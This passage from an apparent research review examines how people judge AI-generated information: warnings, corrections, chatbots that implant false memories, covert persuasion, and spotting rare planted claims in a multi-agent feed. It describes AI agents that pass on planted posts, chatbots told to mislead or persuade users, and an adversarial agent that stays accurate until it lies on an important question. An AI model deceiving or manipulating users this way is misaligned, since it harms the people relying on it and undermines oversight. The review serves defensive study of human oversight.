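| Passage discrediting AI, before the article | 11% | 30% |
| Debunking, after the article | – | 43% |
| Both passage and debunking | – | 76% |

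The passage discrediting AI lowered trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but its effect on reliance was not statistically significant in either. Debunking significantly reduced reliance, and after both measures the article had no reliably detectable influence. It is less clear whether the passage and the debunking differed in their effects, because the difference between 30% and 43% could easily be chance.

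Spearing, Gile and colleagues think that the passage made people suspicious without giving them the knowledge to find anything wrong with the article. Someone who knows little economics can distrust ChatGPT and still have no answer to its economic arguments. Likewise, an analyst who has heard that AI summaries contain errors still can't tell which of this morning's forty items is wrong.

#### Warning people about persuasion

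A different warning worked much better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss a political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that AI models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

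People who had seen the warning changed their views about 48% less than people who hadn't (interval 37% to 60%), but their trust in generative AI barely changed. Spearing, Gile and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which trust fell but most of the article's influence remained. People's stated trust in AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they will discount what a particular AI tells them.

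Orchinik and Rand's warning was mainly about motive, whereas the warning about biased data and invented facts was mainly about competence. The latter did remove more of the article's influence in the second experiment, when it also mentioned malicious users. But the studies also differ in other ways. People can often think of an objection to a political argument, but they can't easily object to a professor's statistics in an article if they have never heard of the professor. Orchinik and Rand also had larger samples, which made a benefit easier to detect.

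Some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no measurable difference. About half of the persuasive effect remained either way. A general warning about hostile intent may be about as useful as one that describes the adversary's aim, at least for political opinions.

### When a chatbot's details become memories

A warning about a source can help only if people connect the belief with that source, and a conversation can stop them from doing so. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a robbery, and most then answered questions about it, some of them misleading. A chatbot that could respond freely questioned one group. It kept suggesting false details, such as a robber's tattoo, even to people who said they weren't sure.

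The misleading questions produced false memories 36.4% of the time with this chatbot, compared with 26.8% with a chatbot that followed a script and 21.6% with an ordinary survey. A week later, the rate for the free-ranging chatbot was almost unchanged at 36.8%, but the survey's had risen to 29.2%, which roughly halved the gap between them.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to the analyst's work. The 180 participants read an article, and some then interacted with a chatbot that slipped small falsehoods into the conversation. These participants formed more false memories of what they had read and became less confident about details they remembered correctly. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, the study was limited because it tested memory immediately and used only one article,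 on a subject with no personal importance to the participants.

Pictures can have a similar effect. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab showed people photographs and later showed some participants AI-generated videos made from altered versions of those photographs. The participants who saw the videos had about twice as many false recollections as a control group.

Nobody in the chatbot experiments had a particular reason to distrust the chatbot, so we don't know how much a warning beforehand would have helped. A warning afterwards seems unlikely to correct a false memory, because someone who remembers a tattoo in the video believes they saw it themselves and has no reason to reconsider when they learn that the chatbot was unreliable. If the analyst discusses a genuine port notice with a compromised agent, a detail the agent added could become part of what the analyst remembers reading in the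 notice.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most of these experiments showed people false or persuasive material directly and tested them soon afterwards. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion in a setting closer to everyday life. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could raise the subject naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

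Velez and colleagues then treated one of their questions as an imaginary vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by about 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while one open conversation moved it by 21 points (interval 17 to 25). A more sensitive measure that combined three questions detected a small covert effect, about a tenth the size of the open one.

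One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was trying to persuade never encountered the subject. The researchers had already added economic news and conversation starters to create more opportunities.

When the subject did come up, the chatbot's brief remarks weren't very persuasive. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who saw its arguments was only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw its arguments more than twice as often as other users, but their views moved no further. The covert effect also seemed larger among people who had recently had a conversation that offered an opening, which suggests that the effect faded over time and gives no hint of a sleeper effect. That comparison is weak because it groups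 people by what they chose to talk about.

Users targeted by covert persuasion were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they trusted it about as much as other users did.

These results are a good reason to doubt that a chatbot can quietly change what large numbers of people think about politics, but they are less reassuring about a mixed feed. The analyst reads the whole summary every morning, so an adversary doesn't have to wait for the right subject to come up. The analyst also has no settled opinion about whether a terminal will close. Believing one falsehood about it could send a client's ships the wrong way, even if the analyst's general views never change.

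### Corrections that help

Discrediting a source can also work if it is similarly specific to the debunking in the economics experiment, which dealt with the article itself. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) attacked the credibility of a claim's source immediately after people had read the claim. Spearing, Gile and colleagues report that people relied less on what such a source had said after being told of its conflict of interest or record of false statements. The insurer would therefore do better to tell the analyst that somebody has planted posts in the forum agent's material than to repeat that AI can make mistakes.

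Corrections also work better if they remind people of the false claim. In *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy*, Kemp, Loaiza and Wahlheim (2022) showed people real and fake headlines, then later showed them real headlines that corrected the fake ones. Some corrections had only a label, and others came right after a reminder of the fake headline. The reminders helped people remember more of the true details and recall that a correction had taken place.

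According to *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025), this comparison shows that the benefit didn't come only from labelling the corrections as true. The paper also describes an earlier study in which reminders made people more confident in the true details they recalled, and less likely to believe a false detail if one came to mind instead.

This goes against older advice never to repeat a falsehood while correcting it, which was sensible because repetition makes claims feel true. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* (2022) explains how both can be right. Seeing a false claim alongside its correction can link the two in memory, so that thinking of the claim also brings the correction to mind. But if the person later can't recall the correction, repeating the false claim has only made it more familiar.

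If the insurer corrects the closure claim by telling the analyst only that "The terminal will operate normally next month," the analyst may not recall the correction when remembering the closure. It would be better to explain that Monday's summary reported a closure for repairs, that the report came from a planted post, and that the port authority has confirmed normal operations. If the analyst had used the closure to explain a drop in traffic, the insurer should also give the real reason for the drop.

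### What perfect source memory would change

A rough calculation shows how much remembering sources could help the analyst on its own. Suppose 87% of people rely on a false claim when they don't know its source is bad, and 50% rely on it even when they know, which is about what Clark and Lewandowsky found with their deepfakes. Suppose also people remember the bad source 8% of the time, as the students did with advertisements in Bell and colleagues' second experiment. Then about 84% would rely on the claim (.08 × .50 + .92 × .87). If everyone remembered the source perfectly, 50% would still rely on it.

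These numbers come from very different experiments, and an analyst with money at stake might discount a known fake far more than people judging a fictional official. But perfect source memory would fully correct the belief only if nobody relied on a source they knew to be bad, and no warning in these experiments stopped people from doing so entirely.

Remembering the source also doesn't undo what the analyst has already concluded from the claim. The client's ships may be on a longer route, and next month's forecast may assume that rival ports will be busy. Neither the route nor the forecast is marked as relying on the forum agent, so the analyst has to work out which plans depended on the closure and change each one.

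People can also correct a belief without remembering its source. For example, an analyst who recalls that the port authority denied the closure can reject the claim without remembering which agent made it.

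## Can people learn which of several AI systems to trust?

Readers who forget where claims came from can still form an opinion of each source over time. The analyst at the shipping insurer might forget every item in a month of summaries and remember only that the forum agent is often wrong. She could then treat its next report with caution, as long as the agent's name appears beside it.

To form this opinion, though, she has to blame each mistake on the agent that made it. Suppose she learns over several months that 20 of the forum agent's claims were false. If she remembers the source of 30% of them and guesses evenly among the four agents for the rest, she will blame the forum agent for about 10 of the errors and each of the other agents for 3 or 4. The forum agent will still have the worst record, but she will have blamed about half of its errors on the other three.

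### One judgement for each aid or one for all

Much of the research on this question concerns people who operate equipment with several automated aids. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) distinguish two ways operators can respond when one aid fails. Operators with component-specific trust lose trust only in the aid that failed, while those with system-wide trust treat the aids as one unit, so the faults of one change their trust in all of them. For example, a driver whose cruise control malfunctions might lose trust only in the cruise control, or might also start to doubt the lane-keeping and the collision warnings.

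In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automated subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. According to Lopez and colleagues, people's trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others.

Simulated flying tasks later gave the opposite result. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to watch two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone mission. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability, rather than judging each aid separately.

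*Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges, with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. Participants performed better overall when they were given information about the aids and feedback on them. But how often they agreed with each aid suggested that they still largely treated the aids as a unit.

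One unreliable aid can make people depend less on many good ones. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports an experiment in which participants monitored eight gauges with the help of eight aids. Seven of the aids were perfect, and the eighth was right 70% of the time. The faulty aid either gave false alarms, reporting failures that hadn't happened, or missed real failures. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the seven perfect aids, but false alarms had a larger effect. They made people less willing to act when a perfect aid gave a warning and to assume that all was well when it didn't.

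A planted report of a terminal closure resembles a false alarm, because it announces trouble that doesn't exist. If these results carry over to text, an analyst who discovers a few planted reports may start to doubt genuine port notices too. An adversary could gain from this even after readers stop believing its lies.

System-wide trust also leads people to trust the bad source too much. Suppose that three of the analyst's agents are right 95% of the time and the forum agent is right 55% of the time. If all four make equal numbers of claims, the summary as a whole is right 85% of the time. An analyst who applies that figure to every claim will trust the good agents 10 points too little and the forum agent 30 points too much. This is a mistake while the summary names the source of each claim, but 85% is the right figure for a claim whose source she has completely forgotten.

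Lopez and colleagues cite experiments in which system-wide trust led people to respond more slowly, perform worse and put more effort into checking aids that were working properly. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) had people monitor two drones while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid, and found that an unreliable drone reduced both their trust in a perfectly reliable drone and their use of it.

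### What helps people keep sources apart

Fighter pilots may be better at learning which of several AI systems to trust. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a US Air Force experiment in which 13 experienced pilots flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator. On each mission, they watched four drones for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. In four of the missions, one drone was unreliable, but the pilots' trust in the others did not fall significantly.

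With only 13 pilots, the experiment could have missed a modest fall in trust, and its lead author, Joseph Lyons, told Dolan that others need to replicate it. If the result holds, one possible explanation is that pilots have long practice in judging equipment, whereas most participants in the gauge experiments were probably students with minimal experience of the system. Lopez and colleagues note that only three studies of trust in multiple aids ran over several days, and that these are among the few that found component-specific trust. An analyst who has read output from the same four agents for a year might therefore distinguish between them better than a student who began using them an hour ago.

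Another possible explanation is that people separate sources that seem different, which would fit the similarity effect in source memory. The evidence is mixed. The Air Force researchers gave some drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, but this made no clear difference to the pilots. Lopez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people controlled four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, and one bad drone still lowered their trust in the others.

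Lopez and colleagues tried voices instead. They asked 82 students to adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant. For half of the students, one voice controlled every room, and for the other half, each room had its own named assistant with its own voice. The assistance worked perfectly for 12 rounds, then failed 40% of the time in the living room for the next 48. The table shows how much students trusted the assistance, on a scale from 0 to 100.

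| | One voice, before failures | One voice, after failures | Four voices, before failures | Four voices, after failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Average of the other three rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |

The failures changed trust only in the living room when students heard four voices, but in every room when they heard one, which Lopez and colleagues take as a sign of system-wide trust. However, trust in the other rooms rose, whereas a faulty aid in the gauge experiments had lowered trust in the good aids. The students who heard one voice also ended up with a larger gap between their trust in the working rooms and in the living room, at 44 points compared with 18. Perhaps the failures made them appreciate the rooms that worked. Those rooms had deserved full trust from the start, so the increase made the students' trust more accurate.

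The number of voices also had no significant effect on how often students used the assistance in each room. Separate voices seem to have changed what students said about the aids more than how they used them. This is weak support for giving every agent in a mixed feed its own voice or face.

Workload may matter too. The students could work at their own pace and do everything by hand, whereas many of the experiments that found system-wide trust imposed time pressure or a second task. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people may need some freedom in how they use the aids before they can judge them individually. But the fighter pilots were also busy, so a heavy workload doesn't always prevent people from judging aids individually.

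Errors were fairly easy to trace in all of these experiments. When the assistant failed to adjust the living-room lights, for example, it said so, but the forum agent won't say when it has passed on a planted post.

### A consistently wrong assistant

People can quickly lose trust in an AI if they find out it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they don't find out. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many people it persuaded in the fifth conversation.

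| Participants' view before the fifth conversation | Told the correct answer each time? | Assistant previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (second experiment) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Confident and correct (third experiment) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

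With feedback, people followed the assistant with the good record far more than the one with the bad record. Without feedback, an assistant's record made no significant difference to how much people followed it. Nearly nine in ten people who were unsure of their answer were still persuaded by an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row, as were almost half of those who were confident and correct.

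People had some sense that they were hearing bad arguments. In the third experiment, among those who received no feedback, the assistant won 81% of the early disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But people who had rejected a false answer didn't become more cautious about the assistant that gave it. In the second experiment, people rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, yet they followed both equally. They seem to have judged each argument on its merits without quite using those judgements to form an opinion of the source.

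Jones and colleagues found that people mostly trusted the assistant from the first conversation and lost trust when feedback showed that it was wrong. They had expected people to be wary at first and to gain trust as the assistant proved reliable. People may similarly trust a new agent in the analyst's summary more than it has earned until somebody checks its claims.

The experiment used one assistant at a time, so it doesn't show whether people can learn which of two assistants is better. That should be harder, because they would also have to remember which one had said what. Ordinary work also gives less clear feedback than the experiment did. The analyst may wait weeks to learn whether a report was true, and her own advice can stop her from finding out. If she tells a client to avoid the terminal, the client won't send ships there and so won't learn whether it was open.

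### When several AIs agree

People who rarely get feedback can still compare sources with one another. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how people use advice from several AIs at once. In their main study, 260 people each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their partner again. For each prediction, they answered, read the predictions and reasoning of one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Every AI was right in exactly 70% of cases.

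People were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one on two tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was about 74% with three AIs and 71% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. Another 88 people, bringing the total to 348, received advice from three AIs with human names, faces and a conversational style. They were no more or less accurate than people with ordinary panels of three.

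When a panel of three AIs unanimously disagreed with a participant's correct answer on the income task, the participant kept that answer only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when the panel was split. The gap was similar for the other tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba call giving up correct answers in this way overreliance, but unanimous panels were usually right, so following them improved overall accuracy or at least did not reduce it.

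People were less likely to follow the majority of AIs when one AI dissented. When all five AIs disagreed with their prediction about reoffending, people switched 67% of the time, compared with 38% when one AI agreed with them. The drop was also significant for predictions about dating, but not for those about income.

Dissent from one AI made people more reluctant to change their minds, even when they were wrong. When they were wrong about reoffending and most or all of the panel was right, they accepted the correction 68% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 35% if one AI dissented. An adversary on the panel could therefore dissent to protect a false belief from correction by four honest AIs.

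Because all the AIs were equally accurate, the experiment can't show whether people would learn to discount a bad AI on the panel. It does show how strongly people respond to agreement among the AIs, but that agreement is informative only to the extent that the AIs are independent.

#### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source that is right 70% of the time says it is true. The odds that the claim is true are now 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1, so confidence should be 70%. Each additional source that agrees, if it is equally accurate and reached its view independently, multiplies the odds by another 2.3. Three such sources bring the odds to about 12.7 to 1, which is a confidence of 93%. But if two of them copied the third, there is only one independent report, and confidence should stay at 70%.

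Most feeds probably fall between these cases. If three agents rely on one shared source for a fifth of their claims and work independently on the rest, and the reader can't tell which claims are which, their agreement justifies about 84% confidence. If they share a source for half of their claims, it justifies 76%.

Even agents built on different models can make the same mistakes without copying each other. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) explains that language models are trained on overlapping data and for similar goals, so when one gives a plausible wrong answer, others often give it too. Agents repeat claims further when they pass them along a chain.

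#### The illusion of consensus

People often give reports that repeat a single source as much weight as independent reports. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, had 240 people read invented news articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts and one pessimistic article. Another group read the same five articles, except that the optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third group read only one optimistic article and one pessimistic article.

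Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with the group that read only two articles, ratings were 15 points higher with four optimistic experts and 13 points higher with one optimistic expert who appeared four times. The two-point difference between those groups could easily be due to chance.

Forgetting the sources doesn't explain this. Participants were good at picking the cited experts out of a list of ten names, and the pattern held even among those who made no mistakes. They knew that all four articles relied on one person, yet they were about as confident as if the articles had relied on four different people. As with the continued influence effect, better memory for sources would not correct this.

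Trusting the single expert might be reasonable, since journalists choose whom to cite and an expert cited by four of them may be unusually good. Yousif and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with student essays about a Swedish tax proposal, because students couldn't have checked the claims themselves. The result was almost the same. In another version, they first asked participants which kind of agreement was more believable, and half chose agreement based on separate sources. Among that half, ratings rose by 20 points with four experts and by 14 with one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of their beliefs.

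The illusion mostly disappeared when the claim was about something that anyone could see. In a story about a bear on a school campus, four witnesses raised ratings by 23 points, but one witness quoted in four articles raised them by only 4. A terminal closure, unlike an economic forecast, can also be observed directly, so the analyst may discount repeated reports of one if she can see that they all rest on one forum post. She would probably find it harder to discount repeated reports of a forecast that port congestion will get worse.

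With enough repetition, people also begin to distinguish several experts from one expert cited repeatedly. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten posts from different news outlets that supported one side of an argument about genetically modified crops. After four posts, people were about equally confident whether the outlets had cited four experts or the same one. With further posts, confidence kept rising if each cited a new expert but levelled off if they kept citing the same one. A second experiment, with posts opposing the crops, gave similar results.

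Readers in both sets of experiments could see whom each article or post cited. If a summary merges several agents' reports and drops their references, even a careful reader cannot tell whether the reports relied on four sources or one.

### A source that earns trust before it lies

An honest but faulty agent and an adversarial one can be right equally often. Suppose two agents each make 100 claims and get 95 right, and an analyst uses only ten of each agent's claims to advise clients. If the faulty agent's five errors fall at random, she can expect about 5% of the advice she bases on its claims to be wrong. If the adversarial agent saves its five lies for the ten claims she uses, half of the advice she bases on them will be wrong.

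The analyst could keep a separate record for claims that lead to action, but there are few of these, so she would learn from it slowly. An agent that has been right about 30 important claims in a row could still have an error rate of nearly 10%, since an agent with that rate would get 30 in a row right about one time in 20. This calculation also assumes the agent's future claims will be like its past ones, but an adversary can behave perfectly until the analyst trusts it. Lies that rare are also hard to notice.

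Jones and colleagues included a short version of this strategy in their experiments. In the first, some participants used an assistant that gave four correct answers and then argued for a false one. It persuaded 23 of 24 people, although they had been unsure at first.

The third experiment was a harder test, because the assistant had to talk people out of a correct answer they were, on average, 95% confident in. It succeeded with 67% of people whose feedback had shown it to be right four times, compared with 38% of those who had heard the same four correct answers without feedback. When feedback had shown the assistant to be wrong every time, it persuaded only 21%. Feedback protected people from a consistently wrong assistant, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to one that was honest until the last question.

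An AI may also gain more from a good record than a person does. In a fourth experiment, participants chatted with an adviser who was either an AI or another participant. After four correct answers, the AI persuaded 90% of those who disagreed with it, compared with 55% after two correct answers and two wrong ones. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect machines to behave consistently and so treat their past performance as a better guide to future performance. That expectation would be reasonable for a faulty gauge, but an adversary can exploit it. The human advisers may also have received less credit for correct answers because they often couldn't explain them convincingly.

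People also had trouble telling deceit from error. After the first experiment, those who had dealt with the always-wrong assistant rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely it was that it had made honest mistakes and how likely it was that somebody had told it to mislead them. They gave honest mistakes 5.7 and instructions to mislead 5.9, even though the assistant did have such instructions. The distinction matters because an analyst who thinks the forum agent is careless will recheck its odd claims, while one who thinks it is hostile should recheck the claims that would do the most harm if false.

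Each of these tests lasted one session and involved a single adviser who told at most one lie after four truths. Nobody seems to have tested people over weeks with one honest AI and another that lies only about important questions.

Consulting more AIs offers only limited protection against such a liar. If three honest, independent AIs are each right 70% of the time about a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 78% of the time. If one of the three always lies about that question, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 49% of the time. With one liar among five AIs, the majority is right 65% of the time. The analyst would do better to ask a single AI she knew to be honest, which would be right 70% of the time. A majority vote that included one liar would beat that only with at least seven AIs, when it would be right 74% of the time.

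## What happens when adversarial messages are rare?

An adversary that wants to keep a reader's trust has to lie rarely, and rare lies are also harder to catch. Their low base rate would make them hard to catch even for an operator (a person whose job is to read, check or act on the output of AI systems) who never got tired or careless. Real operators do worse, because they tend to miss a larger share of lies when there are few to find.

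### The arithmetic of a rare attack

Suppose the analyst's summary has 40 items a day and 5% of them are planted. Over 25 working days, she reads 1,000 items, of which 50 are planted and 950 are genuine. If her sensitivity (d′) is 1 and her criterion is neutral, she flags 69% of the planted items and 31% of the genuine ones.

Over the 25 days she catches about 35 of the 50 planted claims, but she also flags 293 genuine items, so only about one in ten of her flags is right. If half the items were planted, 69% of her flags would be right with the same ability. If each check takes five minutes, she spends about an hour a day checking genuine items she flagged by mistake.

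She could avoid most of this work by being stricter. How strict should she be? Let x be how suspicious an item looks, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. An item at x is e^(d′x) times as likely to turn up among planted claims as among genuine ones. Flagging it is worthwhile when that ratio outweighs both the rarity of planted claims and the cost of a false alarm, which puts the best criterion at

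c = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ]

where p is the base rate, the share of messages that are adversarial. If she merely wants as many correct answers as possible, both mistakes cost the same, and c is ln(19), or 2.94. At that criterion she catches 0.7% of planted claims, or about one in 140.

A planted claim is only 1.65 times as likely as a genuine one to fall at the peak of the planted curve, where a typical planted claim sits. With 19 genuine items for every planted one, a claim at that point has only an 8% chance of being planted, so "genuine" is the better bet. Her overall accuracy rises from 69% to just over 95%, but she would score almost exactly the same by flagging nothing, so an employer who rewards accuracy gives her an incentive to ignore attacks.

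The best criterion changes a great deal when misses cost more than false alarms:

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Planted claims caught, of 50 | Genuine items flagged, of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.4 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 10 times | 22 | 120 | 16% |
| 19 times | 35 | 293 | 11% |
| 100 times | 49 | 833 | 6% |

The neutral criterion is best only if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, she should check almost everything, so her ability to spot planted claims no longer matters.

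Greater sensitivity helps however she weighs missed planted claims against false alarms. With a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion, she would catch 42 planted claims and flag 151 genuine items. Even if she only wanted to maximise correct answers, she would catch 32% of the planted claims.

### What people do when targets are rare

In most experiments on rare targets, people search for something in a picture. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

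People miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between common and rare targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (interval 1.5 to 2.1), while their sensitivity did not reliably change (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The smallest studies tended to report the largest shifts in criterion, so the true average shift may be smaller. Professional radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ significantly from novices.

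A stricter criterion is partly a sensible response to adversarial messages being rare, as the arithmetic shows. In signal detection experiments, people consistently shift their criterion in the right direction when the base rate changes, but by less than would maximise correct answers. The analyst is therefore unlikely to miss 99% of planted claims, though she may miss far more than her employer would want.

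Reading a feed may not work like searching a picture. When people classify items one at a time without feedback, they sometimes become less strict, stretching a category as its members become rarer. The analyst also classifies items one at a time and rarely learns whether she was right, so if the planting stopped, she might begin to see attacks in ordinary forum gossip. But Caruso and colleagues note that in realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards or diseased blood cells, removing feedback usually eliminated the shift towards strictness without reversing it.

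#### Phishing email

Phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, are a closer match to a mixed feed. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people process 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. However, each person in that condition saw only three attacks, which is very few for estimating how often any one person detects them.

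Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez (2024), in *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?*, measured the criterion and sensitivity separately. They trained 593 people on 40 emails, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing. People trained at 25% became slightly stricter about calling an email phishing, and those trained at 50% or 75% became less strict. The frequency of phishing did not significantly affect how much their sensitivity changed. Even 25% is far more phishing than most offices see, but the pattern is the same as in visual search.

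#### Attention over time

People also detect fewer signals the longer they monitor for them. Researchers have attributed this to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, a loss of sensitivity, and lapses in which the person isn't paying attention at all. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* compared the first and last four minutes of an online monitoring task in two experiments, with 102 and 192 people. It reports changes in bias, lapses and guessing.

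Lapses in attention may also explain many failures to spot rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

The usual formulas can't distinguish a lapse from the other two problems. Suppose the analyst skims past a fifth of the items without thinking and judges the rest as before. Her hit rate falls from 69% to 55% and her false alarm rate from 31% to 25%. The formulas then give a d′ of 0.8 and a criterion of 0.3, as if she had become both less able and more cautious.

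An employer has to know why its analysts miss attacks. Training can raise sensitivity and new incentives can loosen the criterion, but neither will prevent lapses. Shorter shifts can prevent lapses, but they may not help a well-rested analyst who has concluded that attacks hardly ever happen.

### Oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this framework to people who supervise AI. They argue that oversight can reduce risk only if people reliably detect errors, which depends on their sensitivity and their criterion (or "response bias"). Features of the task, the system and the person can affect both.

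Langer and colleagues extend the framework from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, and point out that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. A mixed feed likewise needs a standard for what counts as adversarial. For example, a competitor might post a true report about delays at one port and leave out worse delays at another. Until the insurer decides whether such a post is adversarial, nobody can score flagging it as a hit or a false alarm.

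*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks monitoring into three requirements. The relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. The first two requirements mainly concern sensitivity. For example, if the summary leaves out the age of the forum account behind a claim, the analyst can't use it to tell planted posts from genuine ones. If the age appears in a crowded table she has ten seconds to read, she may not notice it. Clearer displays, well-chosen alerts and training can help.

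Interpretation includes much of what shifts the criterion, such as prior beliefs and the perceived downsides of errors and of intervening, which Gaube and colleagues list. An analyst who thinks attacks are rare, or who expects a complaint whenever she delays a report, will want more evidence before she flags anything. Gaube and colleagues also warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. Such a target makes every false alarm worse for the analyst, so it makes the criterion stricter even if nobody intended that.

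### Do overseers notice bad output?

People can fail to notice AI errors even when the errors are common. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but its accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and 0% in the last block.

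Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes. Anyone who had worked out what was happening in the last block could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer.

Half of the participants had to judge each recording themselves before seeing the AI's answer. Their unassisted accuracy held steady, so the AI was leading them to abandon answers they could reach alone. Judging first didn't protect them, and in the last block they did worse than participants who didn't judge first (52% compared with 65%). Confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest they may have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice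 could have affected the results.

Overseers also correct some kinds of AI error less than others. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an AI. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

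When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark. By the study's regression estimate, the AI label widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%, although the raw averages differed by only 0.2. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Teachers could do the sum in seconds in either case, so the difference probably reflects their willingness to overrule the AI rather than their ability to see the error.

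### Working with a compromised agent

The most direct evidence on hostile AI comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). In a simulated workplace, 303 people used AI agents for ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or preparing a medical report. Each person completed three of nine scenarios in about 40 minutes, and the agent was compromised in every scenario. Participants thought they were there to do the tasks, and the researchers asked only afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

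Each person saw one of three kinds of warning. The table counts anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" as having noticed something.

| Warning | Noticed something wrong |
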